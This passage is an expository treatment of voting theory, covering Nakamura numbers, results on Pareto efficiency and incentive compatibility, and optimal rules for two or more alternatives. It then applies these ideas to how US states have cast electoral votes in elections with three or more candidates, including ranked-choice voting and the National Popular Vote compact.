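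A winning coalition is a set of voters large enough to make one alternative beat another. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. If there are fewer alternatives than this number, cycles are impossible. Otherwise, some combination of rankings produces one. Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, give the formula for *n* voters with one vote each, when a winning coalition needs *q* of them:

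Nakamura number = n/(n − q), rounded up to a whole number

For a simple majority of five voters, *q* is 3 and the formula gives 5/2, which rounds up to 3. Any two majorities share at least one voter, but no voter belongs to all three of the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. Simple majority therefore cannot produce a cycle with two alternatives, but it can with three.

| Voters | Votes needed | n/(n − q) | Nakamura number | Alternatives it can handle without cycles |
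|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5, a simple majority | 2.25 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 6, exactly two thirds | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 7, more than two thirds | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 67, more than two thirds | 3.03 | 4 | 3 |

A rule with a threshold of exactly two thirds can produce a cycle here, just as simple majority can. If three of the nine voters hold each of the rankings in the earlier three-voter majority cycle, each alternative in the cycle beats the next by six votes to three.

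If seven of the nine votes are necessary, at most two voters can disagree with each step of a cycle. A cycle of three alternatives has three steps, so at most six voters disagree with at least one step. The other voters, at least three of them, would have to prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, which is impossible for anyone with a consistent ranking.

Raising the threshold can leave a committee undecided. If seven votes are needed and the voters split six to three, neither of two alternatives beats the other. Freixas and Kurz note that such deadlocks are possible under every rule with a Nakamura number above 3, unless some voter has a veto. A committee that raises its threshold to avoid cycles therefore needs another way to choose among the alternatives that remain unbeaten, such as keeping the status quo.

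The formula for equal voters can be misleading when groups have different weights. In the earlier three-group example, the weights are 6, 8 and 10, and a two-thirds rule requires 16 of the 24 votes. Groups 1 and 2 have only 14 between them, so every winning coalition includes group 3, which gives it a veto. Because of this veto, the Nakamura number is infinite by definition, and cycles are impossible with any number of alternatives, since each step would have to agree with group 3's ranking.

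### Sincere rankings and fixed internal rules

Weighted committee games take each group's ranking of the alternatives as given, even if its members disagree or their majority preferences form a cycle. The calculations for the International Monetary Fund, for example, start with each director's ranking and leave out how the countries in the director's constituency arrived at it.

They also cannot describe a group that divides its weight, as under the proportional rule. In case 2 of the three-group example, group 2 gives five votes to *a* and three to *b*, but under plurality a single ranking worth eight votes gives all eight to one alternative. One could treat group 2 as two groups with five and three votes, but that split would change with its members' opinions.

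The influence figures are based on the assumption that groups submit sincere rankings. Under plurality, weights of 6, 8 and 10 are equivalent to 3, 5 and 6, so group 1 has an influence of 0.444. Part of this comes from situations like case 1, where *c* wins if group 1 sincerely puts *a* first, but *b* wins if group 1 puts *b* first. This counts as influence because a different ranking changes the winner, but a sincere group 1 does not use the opportunity to get a result it prefers. Kurz and colleagues write that one could extend the measure to strategic groups. The analyst would first have to find the voting equilibrium for each combination of rankings, which is usually difficult.

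## Whether an efficient rule can also reward honest reporting

Block voting can leave every group worse off, both when there are two alternatives and when the alternatives lie on a line. A different top-level rule might solve this if it produced efficient outcomes and gave each group a reason to report its members' preferences honestly. Kikuchi and Koriyama's *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) proves that only a dictatorship does both.

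### The theorem

The theorem treats each group as one agent. The agent's payoff from each alternative is a number between 0 and 1, such as the average payoff of the group's members. Each agent knows its own payoffs and reports them, and the rule then picks an alternative, possibly by lottery.

A rule is efficient here if no other rule Pareto dominates it in expected payoffs. These payoffs are judged before anyone knows their preferences, as when a group writes a constitution. A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honest reporting is best for each agent on average when the others are honest. With two or more agents and two or more alternatives, a rule meets both requirements only if the same agent's favourite always wins.

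The theorem also applies to runoffs, repeated ballots and other procedures in which groups never report their payoffs. As with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, an official could play the groups' equilibrium strategies for them, turning the procedure into an incentive-compatible rule with the same outcomes.

As in the two-alternative model, every combination of payoffs must be possible and ties must have probability zero, but opinions may be correlated or one-sided. Agents cannot pay each other, so a rule cannot discourage exaggeration by charging groups that claim to care a lot.

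### Efficient rules maximise a weighted sum

The first half of the proof shows that a rule is efficient exactly when it picks the alternative *x* with the largest value of

λ₁u₁(x) + λ₂u₂(x) + … + λₙuₙ(x)

for some fixed weights λᵢ that are zero or more and add up to 1. Here uᵢ(x) is agent *i*'s payoff from *x*. The proof is essentially the one for two alternatives, and it again relies on ties having probability zero.

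Ties would matter because some weights can be zero. If only agent 1 has any weight and is indifferent between *a* and *b*, the weighted sum is the same for both, even if everyone else prefers *a*. For problems where this can happen, Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"Near" weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima*, describe efficient outcomes by maximising several weighted sums in turn.

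### Why agents exaggerate

Suppose a rule maximises a weighted sum of reported payoffs and is not a dictatorship. At least two agents have positive weight, so one of them has at most half of the total weight. Suppose this agent likes *a* best and *c* least.

Raising the reported score of *a* can only change the winner to *a*, and lowering the score of *c* can only change the winner from *c* to something else. Neither change can hurt the agent. Each has some chance of helping, because the other agents together have at least as much weight as this agent and their payoffs can take any values. An agent whose true payoffs from *a* and *c* are 0.8 and 0.3 therefore does better on average by reporting 1 and 0, so the rule is not incentive compatible.

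### The middle score

With two alternatives, this argument determines the whole report and gives winner-take-all, but with three, it does not determine the score of the middle one. Suppose three groups have equal weight, and group 1's true payoffs are 0.8 from *a*, 0.6 from *b* and 0.3 from *c*. The other two groups' combined scores for *a*, *b* and *c* can take two forms. If they are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.7, *c* is the main threat. If they are 0.9, 1.2 and 0.4, the race is between *a* and *b*.

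| Group 1's scores for *a*, *b*, *c* | Totals if *c* is the threat | Winner | Totals if *a* and *b* are close | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 (honest) | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | *c* | 1.7, 1.8, 0.7 | *b* |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.7 | *c* | 1.9, 1.8, 0.4 | *a* |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.2, 1.9, 1.7 | *b* | 1.9, 2.2, 0.4 | *b* |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0.9, 1.7 | *c* | 1.9, 1.2, 0.4 | *a* |

If group 1 exaggerates only its best and worst scores, *a* wins the close race instead of *b*. Group 1 must score *b* above 0.8 to keep *c* out when *c* is the threat, but below 0.7 to elect *a* in the close race. If *p* is the probability that *c* is the threat, giving *b* a score of 1 always earns group 1 a payoff of 0.6, while giving *b* a score of 0 earns it 0.8 − 0.5*p* on average, so the high score is better when *p* is above 0.4.

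The best middle score sometimes lies between the extremes. If the others gave *c* only 1.5 in the first situation, any score for *b* between 0.6 and 0.7 would elect *b* in that situation and *a* in the close race. Group 1 would have to know the other groups' likely scores quite precisely to choose a score in that range.

### What a rule can learn from honest reports

A group whose payoffs from *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.5, 0.3 and 0 has half as much at stake as one whose payoffs are 1, 0.6 and 0, so an efficient rule should sometimes give it less influence. But the two groups would make the same choice between any two lotteries over the alternatives. If they have the same beliefs about the other groups, any report that is best for one is also best for the other. Kikuchi and Koriyama trace the impossibility to this conflict between efficiency, which requires information about how much is at stake,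 and honest reporting, which cannot reliably supply it.

A rule can still elicit how much a group likes its second choice. A group with payoffs of 1, 0.6 and 0 from *a*, *b* and *c* would rather have *b* for certain than an even chance of *a* or *c*, while one with payoffs of 1, 0.2 and 0 would rather take the chance. With two alternatives there is no middle alternative, so a rule can elicit only which one a group prefers. The best achievable rules are therefore quite different in the two cases.

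### The best rules for two alternatives

*Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) shows that when agents' preferences are independent, the incentive-compatible rule with the highest total payoff is a weighted majority vote. Each agent's weight is the average amount it gains when its preferred alternative wins.

In the earlier example with Florida, New York and Wyoming, this result oddly implies that the best rule for the average person would let Florida decide everything. The margins have the same distribution in every state, so the weights are proportional to population, and Florida has 51.6 percent of the three states' people. Letting Florida decide gives an average payoff of 0.258, compared with 0.250 under winner-take-all and 0.329 under the popular vote.

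If the designer counts each state equally instead of each person, the states have equal weights and any two outvote the third, as under winner-take-all. So no incentive-compatible rule can make all three states better off than winner-take-all does. The states cannot achieve the profile that gave each of them 0.271 unless someone can check or enforce how they allocate their votes.

For agents who are alike in advance, the best rule is a majority vote with a suitable threshold. If opponents of a reform lose twice as much on average as its supporters gain, the reform should need more than two thirds of the votes. If the two sides have the same amount at stake on average, ordinary majority rule is best.

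#### Correlated opinions

In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) show that correlation can change this. In their example, three agents choose between *A* and *B*. Half the time, most agents slightly prefer *A*, but the occasional supporter of *B* usually cares three times as much. The other half of the time, *A* and *B* switch roles.

If exactly one agent supports *B*, that agent probably feels strongly and the other two do not, so *B* should win. If exactly two support *B*, the lone supporter of *A* probably feels strongly, so *A* should win. The rule "choose *B* if an odd number of agents support it" gives both results. In the example, it is incentive compatible and better for everyone than majority rule. Schmitz and Tröger call it fragile, and a small change in the agents' beliefs could easily give them a reason to lie.

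#### Rules that must treat agents alike

*Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) studies bodies that must give every member the same vote. It shows that with two members, a majority vote with some threshold is still best, but that with three or more members who differ in how much they usually have at stake, a rule under which members report how strongly they feel can do better.

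In one example, two agents would almost always either gain 10 from a reform or lose 100, and a third would almost always gain or lose 1. If votes count equally and carry no information about strength of preference, the best rule requires unanimity, which gives a total expected payoff of 21/8, or about 2.6. A better rule uses reported gains and losses to adopt the reform also when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which raises the total to about 5.

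To keep the third agent honest, this rule also adopts the reform after some combinations of reports that almost never occur, such as all three agents reporting −100. The third agent's report then barely changes the chance of reform, while the other two reports change it a lot. In effect, the rule uses the size of the reports to determine who should have more weight. A body that could openly assign unequal weights would not need this rule. Azrieli and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends delicately on everyone knowing how the payoffs are distributed.

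### The best rules for three or more alternatives

There is no general solution for three or more alternatives, and Kikuchi and Koriyama leave the question to future work. In some special cases, the best rules are surprisingly close to efficient.

#### Two agents and a compromise

Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, study two agents with opposite rankings. Agent 1 ranks the alternatives *A*, *B*, *C*, and agent 2 ranks them *C*, *B*, *A*. Each gets a payoff of 1 from their favourite and 0 from their last choice. Their payoffs from the compromise *B*, t₁ and t₂, are private and lie between 0 and 1. Since the best and worst payoffs are fixed, each agent can misreport only their payoff from *B*.

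If both agents count equally, *B* should win when t₁ + t₂ is more than 1. Suppose the rule otherwise tosses a coin between *A* and *C*, which is worth 0.5 to each agent. An agent who gets 0.6 from *B* prefers it to the coin toss, so they report 1. An agent who gets 0.4 from *B* prefers the coin toss and reports 0.

To stop this, a rule has to make agents give up some of their chance of getting their favourite in exchange for the compromise. It could give agent 1 a chance of 1 − t₂ of getting *A* whenever *B* loses. Agent 1 would then prefer the compromise exactly when t₁ is more than 1 − t₂, which is when *B* should win. Similarly, agent 2 would need a chance of 1 − t₁ of getting *C*. But the two chances add up to 2 − t₁ − t₂, which is more than 1 whenever *B* loses. If t₁ and t₂ are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average chances of *A*, *B* and *C* would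 be 1/3, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 7/6 rather than the required 1. Börgers and Postl prove that every honest and efficient rule would need the same averages, so no such rule exists.

The best incentive-compatible rule nevertheless loses only about 0.015 percent of the efficient total payoff. It nearly matches the efficient rule, except that it rejects the compromise if either agent values it at less than about 0.08. A rule that ignored t₁ and t₂ would lose a seventh of the total, because it would yield an average of 1 instead of 7/6. Börgers and Postl repeated the calculation for 100 distributions of payoffs and never found a loss above 0.025 percent.

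This is encouraging, but the rule would be hard to use. When it rejects the compromise, it chooses between *A* and *C* with probabilities that follow no obvious pattern, and those probabilities give the agents their incentive to report honestly.

#### Two kinds of ballot

Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, proposes a simpler rule. Each voter ranks three alternatives and chooses whether to give the second choice a high or a low score. The high score makes the second choice more likely to win and both the first and last choices less likely to win. Voters therefore choose the high score if they like their second choice almost as much as their first, and the low score otherwise.

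Kim works out an example with two voters who are equally likely to hold any ranking. Each gets 1 from their first choice, 0 from their last, and an amount from their second that is equally likely to be anything in between. The best rule that uses only rankings is Borda, with a total expected payoff of 1.583. Kim's rule offers two ballots for each ranking, one scoring the second choice at 0.854 and the other at 0.354. Voters prefer the higher score if their second choice is worth more than about 0.707 to them, and the lower score if it is worth less. This raises the total expected payoff to 1.625. An efficient rule with full information would achieve 1.639, so the extra ballot yields three quarters of the possible gain over Borda.

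Kim proves that an incentive-compatible rule of this kind beats every rule based on rankings alone if there are at least five voters with the same distribution of payoffs. The result requires that no alternative be known in advance to be more popular than another, so it doesn't cover a group choosing among a well-known front-runner and two outsiders. When *b* and *c* are known to be popular, even Borda stops being incentive compatible. A voter who ranks the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, and likes *b* almost as much as *a*, can gain by putting *b* first to keep *c* from winning.

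#### Rules that respond smoothly

Kim's rule jumps when a voter's payoff from the second choice passes 0.707. A designer might prefer a rule that responds gradually, but *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) shows that a strong enough requirement that the rule respond gradually forces it to use only rankings.

To see why, suppose one voter has payoffs of 1, 0.6 and 0 and another has payoffs of 1, 0.2 and 0. If the rule is incentive compatible and continuous, dividing all of a voter's payoffs by 1,000 does not change the lottery the voter can expect. The two voters' payoffs are then almost identical, at 0.001, 0.0006 and 0 and at 0.001, 0.0002 and 0. A rule that treats nearly identical payoffs nearly alike, however small they are, must therefore give both voters the same lottery. With a weaker form of continuity, a rule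 can still respond to the relative value of the second choice.

All these results rely on knowing how preferences are distributed. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) give a guarantee that holds for any preferences. They construct a lottery based on voters' rankings, under which reporting honestly is always a voter's best strategy. Its expected total payoff is at least a fixed multiple of m^(−3/4) of the highest possible, where *m* is the number of alternatives. With 16 times as many alternatives, the guaranteed share falls to an eighth.

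### Alternatives on a line

The impossibility theorem assumes that every combination of payoffs is possible, so it does not cover single-peaked preferences. When the alternatives lie on a line, a rule can be both strategy-proof and efficient. The median rule is both if there is an odd number of agents, each with one ideal point, and all lose the same amount for each unit of distance from it.

This solution fails for groups whose members disagree, because such groups gain from block voting. It also fails if some agents care more than others about each unit of distance, because the median does not reflect these differences.

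In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi look for the rule with the highest expected total payoff when preferences are single-crossing. Such a rule does not measure how strongly people feel about each decision, but a designer can choose it using what is generally known about their preferences. For example, if people who want higher taxes usually have more at stake than those who want lower ones, a committee using Moulin's fixed votes could place more of them at high rates without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

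### Linking many decisions

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that a group can also come as close to efficiency as it likes by linking enough independent decisions of the same kind. Across these decisions, each agent has to report strong and weak preferences about as often as it is expected to have them, so it cannot claim to feel strongly every time.

Suppose three groups with equal weight vote on a series of yes-or-no questions. On each question, a group is equally likely to be for or against, and its margin is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, independently of the other groups and questions. If all groups reported their margins honestly and the larger total won, each group's average payoff would be 0.3375. In a single vote, every group would claim a margin of 1, and the average payoff would fall to 0.3.

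Suppose each group must mark exactly five of ten questions as important, and the rule treats its margin as 1 on those questions and 0.2 on the rest. Marking a question raises a group's chance of winning it from 62.5 to about 81 percent. Since this increase is the same for every question, a group does best by marking the questions on which its margin really is 1.

The quota does not always match the number of questions a group considers important. A group with seven important questions has to report two of them as unimportant. On average, groups have to misreport 12 percent of the questions when there are ten, 4 percent when there are 100 and 1.3 percent when there are 1,000, so the outcome approaches efficiency only slowly as the number of questions grows.

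The designer also has to know how often each group feels strongly. If a group has a strong opinion on eight questions in ten but its quota lets it mark only five, it has less influence than an efficient rule would give it. Groups need to know most of the agenda before they decide which questions to mark, and a group's payoff from one question can't depend on the outcome of another. With three alternatives, the quotas have to cover how often a group reports each ranking and how much it likes its second choice, so it takes many more decisions before the group's actual preferences match them. A parliament that votes hundreds of times a year might be able to use such quotas for routine bills, but a party that elects a leader every few years could not.

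## How US states have cast their votes with three or more candidates

For more than two centuries, American states have chosen their own rules for casting electoral votes. The few presidential elections with more than two serious candidates have involved regional candidates, joint slates and a decision by the House of Representatives.

### The majority requirement

Under the Twelfth Amendment, the House chooses the president from the top three candidates if none has a majority of all appointed electors. Each state has one vote, and a candidate needs 26 of the 50. Since the amendment took effect, the House has chosen a president this way only once, in 1825, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contingent Election of the President and Vice President by Congress* (2020). That year, a delegation could cast its state's vote only if a majority of its members present agreed on a candidate,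 but today's House could adopt a different rule. The District of Columbia has three electoral votes but no vote in the House.

A state that wants to stop the leading candidate has to help the strongest challenger when a plurality is enough to win, but when a majority is required, a vote for any other candidate does just as much to keep the leader from winning outright.

In the three-group example, the weights are 6, 8 and 10, so a majority is 13 votes. Suppose group 1 gives all six of its votes to *a*, and in a second stage each group's delegation has one vote and the same preferences as the group's members.

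- In case 1, *a* has 6 votes, *b* has 8 and *c* has 10. Plurality would elect *c*, but here nobody has a majority, and the delegations of groups 1 and 2 can elect *b*.
- In case 2, *a* has 11 votes, *b* has 3 and *c* has 10. Again nobody has a majority, and since group 2 leans towards *a*, the same two delegations can elect *a*.

Under plurality, group 1 could not get both results with any single division of its votes. But real delegations may not share their voters' preferences, and the second stage gives Wyoming as many votes as California. Miller (2011) recounts in *Why the Electoral College is good for political science (and public choice)* that James Madison expected large states to unite behind a candidate early to avoid a final choice dominated by small states.

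### How winner-take-all spread

In the first presidential elections, some state legislatures chose the electors themselves, some states elected them by district, and others used the winner-take-all rule, or "general ticket", a statewide vote for a whole slate of electors.

In 1800, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Monroe that everyone agreed districts would be best if all states used them. But ten of the 16 states used the general ticket or left the choice to their legislatures, so he thought it "folly or worse for the other six not to follow". Virginia, Jefferson's state, switched from districts to the general ticket for that year's election. Miller thinks John Adams might otherwise have won enough Virginia districts to remain president.

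By 1832, every state except South Carolina chose its electors by popular vote, and by 1836 all of those states used the general ticket. According to Miller, the main motive was probably party advantage at first, later reinforced by the wish to increase the state's influence.

This history fits the prediction that groups will choose winner-take-all, but it is weak evidence for the reason behind that prediction, because a party that expects to carry a state gains from winner-take-all whether or not the state's voters do. Also, once two national parties had formed, most states were choosing between two candidates, so their choice of rule is weak evidence of what a state should do with three.

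The two motives can still be hard to separate. In the mid-1990s, Florida's legislature considered choosing the state's presidential electors by district and rejected the idea. Miller calculates that the change would have cut a Florida voter's chance of deciding a random two-candidate election to about a third of a Montana voter's, which had been the lowest in the country. With the votes cast in 2000, the change would also have made Al Gore president.

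### Elections with more than two candidates

| Election | Electoral votes | Majority | Leader's share of the popular vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1824 | Jackson 99, Adams 84, Crawford 41, Clay 37 | 131 | 42% |
| 1836 | Van Buren 170, Harrison 73, White 26, Webster 14, Mangum 11 | 148 | 51% |
| 1860 | Lincoln 180, Breckinridge 72, Bell 39, Douglas 12 | 152 | 40% |
| 1912 | Wilson 435, Roosevelt 88, Taft 8 | 266 | 42% |
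| 1992 | Clinton 370, Bush 168, Perot 0 | 270 | 43% |

#### 1824: the House decides

In the 1824 presidential election, all four candidates belonged to the same party. Henry Clay won all 16 of Ohio's electoral votes with 38.5 percent of its popular vote, ahead of Andrew Jackson with 37.0 and John Quincy Adams with 24.6. New York's electors, whom the legislature chose, cast 26 votes for Adams, five for William Crawford, four for Clay and one for Jackson.

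No candidate won a majority, so the choice went to the House, which could not consider Clay because he had finished fourth. Miller describes Clay as the centrist between Adams and Jackson and almost everyone's second choice. Miller thinks the House, where Clay was Speaker, would probably have elected him if it could.

If Adams had won Crawford's five votes in New York, Crawford would have fallen to 36, one behind Clay. The House would then have chosen among Jackson, Adams and Clay, and Adams would probably have lost. Extra weight can therefore make an alternative lose under the American rule, which the proof for two alternatives relies on never happening.

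Clay backed Adams, who won 13 of the 24 states in the House, including Kentucky, Missouri and Ohio, the three states Clay had carried. Adams had received only 5.4 percent of the popular vote in Missouri. Members of Congress made the decisive strategic choices after the voters and electors had cast their votes.

#### 1836: regional candidates

The Whigs ran several candidates against Martin Van Buren in 1836, but generally only one in each state, so most voters still chose between two candidates and the Whigs did not split their own vote. Under a national plurality rule this would have been a poor plan, since William Henry Harrison, the strongest Whig, finished 97 electoral votes behind Van Buren. But all 124 electoral votes against Van Buren counted equally toward denying him a majority, even though they were spread over four candidates.

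The plan failed because Van Buren won 170 electoral votes. If Harrison had also carried Pennsylvania's 30, Van Buren would have had only 140 and the House would have chosen the president. If anyone acted strategically, it was the party. The Congressional Research Service says the Whigs could not agree on a single candidate, so running several may have been a response to disagreement rather than a plan.

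Electors could also upset a party's plans. Virginia's 23 Democratic electors refused to vote for Van Buren's running mate, Richard Johnson, which left Johnson short of a majority. The Senate then elected him vice president.

#### 1860: joint slates

Abraham Lincoln faced three opponents in the 1860 presidential election: Stephen Douglas, John Breckinridge and John Bell. In Missouri, for example, the vote was so split that Douglas won all nine electoral votes with 35.5 percent of the popular vote, 429 votes ahead of Bell.

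In New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island, Lincoln's opponents tried to avoid this by forming joint slates, whose electors would support different candidates. New York mattered most because without its 35 electoral votes, Lincoln would have had 145, seven short of a majority. But Lincoln won 53.7 percent of the vote there, so combining the opposition's votes was not enough.

New Jersey's joint slate had three electors for Douglas, two for Breckinridge and two for Bell. Voters chose seven electors individually, usually with a ballot that a party had printed. Some Douglas supporters resented the agreement and issued a ballot with seven Douglas electors, including the three on the joint slate.

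| Electors' candidate | Ballots listing them | Votes for each elector | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas, on the joint slate | Joint and all-Douglas | 62,309 to 62,801 | 3 of 3 |
| Lincoln | Republican | 58,315 to 58,345 | 4 of 7 |
| Breckinridge or Bell, on the joint slate | Joint | 56,182 to 58,210 | 0 of 4 |

In 1860, Lincoln won four of New Jersey's seven electoral votes, although most of the state's voters opposed him. The parties opposing him had agreed on a joint slate of electors, but the strategy needed their voters' cooperation. Burlingame, in *Why Lincoln Won in 1860*, attributes the result to opponents of Lincoln who refused to support the slate. The strongest of its four defeated electors lost by only 124 votes.

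Better cooperation among Lincoln's opponents would not have changed the national result. Miller calculates that Lincoln would still have won a majority of electoral votes if a single opponent had received every vote cast against him. Lincoln's support was concentrated in the free states, where he won nearly all the electoral votes.

#### 1912 and 1992: no agreement

In 1912, the Republican vote split between President William Howard Taft and his predecessor, Theodore Roosevelt. Taft received 23.2 percent of the vote and Roosevelt 27.4 percent, together more than Woodrow Wilson's 41.8 percent, but Wilson carried 40 of the 48 states. The split began with the party's politicians, and too few voters moved from one Republican to the other to overcome it. Nobody collected voters' full rankings, so it is uncertain whether either Republican would have beaten Wilson if the other had not run.

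In 1992, Bill Clinton won a majority of the vote only in Arkansas and the District of Columbia. Ross Perot received 18.9 percent of the national vote but no electoral votes. Other voters who preferred Perot may have voted strategically for Clinton or George Bush, but vote totals alone cannot distinguish them from people who preferred Clinton or Bush.

Perot's support was spread across the country. George Wallace had won fewer votes in 1968, 13.5 percent, but most of his support was in the South, and he received 46 electoral votes. Wallace had made his electors promise to vote for him or for anyone he named, so that he could bargain if neither major candidate had a majority of the electoral votes. Richard Nixon won a majority, so Wallace had no bargaining power.

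The majority requirement also changes the case for the proportional rule. In the two-candidate simulation, every state gained when all states switched to it. But if all states had used it in 1992, Clinton would have won roughly 43 percent of the electoral votes, short of a majority, and the House would have chosen the president. A state comparing the two rules would have had to predict how the 50 state delegations in the House would vote.

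These elections cannot establish which rule is best for a state, because there are too few of them, no state used two rules in the same election, and the politicians who chose the rules often wanted their own party to win. They can still disprove a general claim. For example, the 1824 election shows that extra votes can hurt a candidate.

### Alternatives to winner-take-all

#### Colorado's proportional proposal

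In 2004, Colorado's voters rejected a proposal to divide the state's nine electoral votes proportionally, starting with that year's election. Their decision is consistent with states being reluctant to give up winner-take-all while others keep it, but Republicans also had a partisan reason to oppose the proposal, since they expected their candidate to carry the state.

The proposal would have had a much larger effect with three candidates than in an ordinary election. In 1992, Clinton won all eight of Colorado's electoral votes with 40.1 percent of the popular vote, against 35.9 for Bush and 23.3 for Perot. Dividing the electoral votes proportionally and rounding to whole votes would have given Clinton three, Bush three and Perot two. That would have reflected Colorado's opinions better but made a national majority harder to reach.

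#### Maine and Nebraska

Maine has used its district rule since 1972 and Nebraska since 1992. Under this rule, a candidate who loses the state can still win an electoral vote by carrying a congressional district. Nebraska first divided its votes in 2008 and Maine in 2016, and both states did so in 2020 and 2024.

The district rule used by Maine and Nebraska helps a third candidate only if their support is concentrated in one district. Perot finished second in Maine in 1992 with 30.4 percent of the vote but carried neither district, so Clinton won all four electoral votes. Miller notes that the two states lose little influence by using the rule, because in a small state it hardly differs from winner-take-all.

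#### Ranked-choice voting in Maine and Alaska

Maine has used ranked-choice voting for president since 2020 and Alaska since 2024. Both states decide how to cast their electoral votes by instant runoff, a rule designed for three or more candidates. Alaska gives all three of its electoral votes to the statewide winner, while Maine applies instant runoff separately to the statewide vote and to the vote in each district.

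Instant runoff can prevent a state from giving its votes to a candidate whom most voters rank last. In the earlier example where the plurality winner, *a*, had the lowest average payoff, instant runoff eliminates *b* and then elects *c*, which raises the average payoff from 0.40 to 0.50. Electing *b*, the median, would raise it to 0.70.

It also does not solve the strategic problem between states. In case 1 of the three-group example, 60 percent of group 1's members rank *a* first, so the group would still give *a* all six votes, and *c* would still win under plurality.

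Ranked ballots could even make a decision by the House more likely. Perot finished 316 votes ahead of Bush in Maine in 1992. Under instant runoff, Bush would have been eliminated first, and his supporters' second choices would have decided between Clinton and Perot. If enough Bush supporters had preferred Perot, he would have won electoral votes that he did not win under plurality.

So far, transfers have not decided any electoral votes in either state, because every winner has had a majority of first choices. Alaska's voters approved the state's system in 2020, narrowly rejected repeal in 2024, and rejected it again in 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). The unofficial 2026 result was 53.52 percent against repeal and 46.48 percent in favour (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*).

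### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

The compact's members have to give their electoral votes to the national winner only if together they have at least 270 electoral votes on 20 July of the election year. According to the campaign group National Popular Vote (2026), 18 states and the District of Columbia had joined by November 2026. They have 222 electoral votes, which is 48 short of the 270 needed.

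In that month's elections, Democrats won control of both legislative chambers and the governorship in Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which together have 61 electoral votes. Any four of these states that include Pennsylvania and Michigan would be enough to bring the compact into effect. The compact's progress depends heavily on party control, as the spread of winner-take-all did.

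#### Who would gain

*Exploring the Effects on the Electoral College* (Laurent, Le Breton and colleagues, 2019) analysed compacts in a simplified Electoral College where every electoral vote represents the same number of people. The compacts take effect as soon as members sign. One kind gives its members' electoral votes to the winner of the popular vote within the member states, and the other gives them to the winner of the national popular vote.

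Kikuchi and Koriyama report that as a regional compact grows, its members' welfare first rises and then falls, while non-members always lose. Total welfare falls unless more than about 64 percent of states join. A national compact raises total welfare as it grows, and even non-members mostly benefit.

A regional compact acts like one large winner-take-all state, so it gains influence at the expense of states outside it. These welfare results all assume two candidates, in which case the popular-vote winner always has majority support. With three candidates, the popular-vote winner may be the one most voters like least, so the results do not show that a national popular vote would raise welfare.

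#### Three or more candidates

Once in force, the compact would give the winner of the national popular vote at least 270 electoral votes, so the House would not have to choose the president. In effect, it would replace the majority requirement with a plurality rule. Miller warns of a dispute if a candidate won this way with only about 35 percent of the vote. Member states whose voters preferred someone else would have a strong reason to break their promise.

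Ranked ballots create another difficulty for the compact. It adds up the votes that each state officially reports for each candidate, and member states must accept those reports as conclusive. It has no procedure for transferring votes, so the total could depend on whether a state reports first choices or the final round of its instant runoff.

If Maine had used instant runoff in 1992 and reported only the final round, Bush's national total would have lost all of his roughly 206,500 votes there. Those votes would have counted for Clinton or Perot instead, while Bush's votes in other states still counted for him. Reporting first choices would treat Maine's voters like voters in other states, but their lower rankings would then have no effect on the national result.
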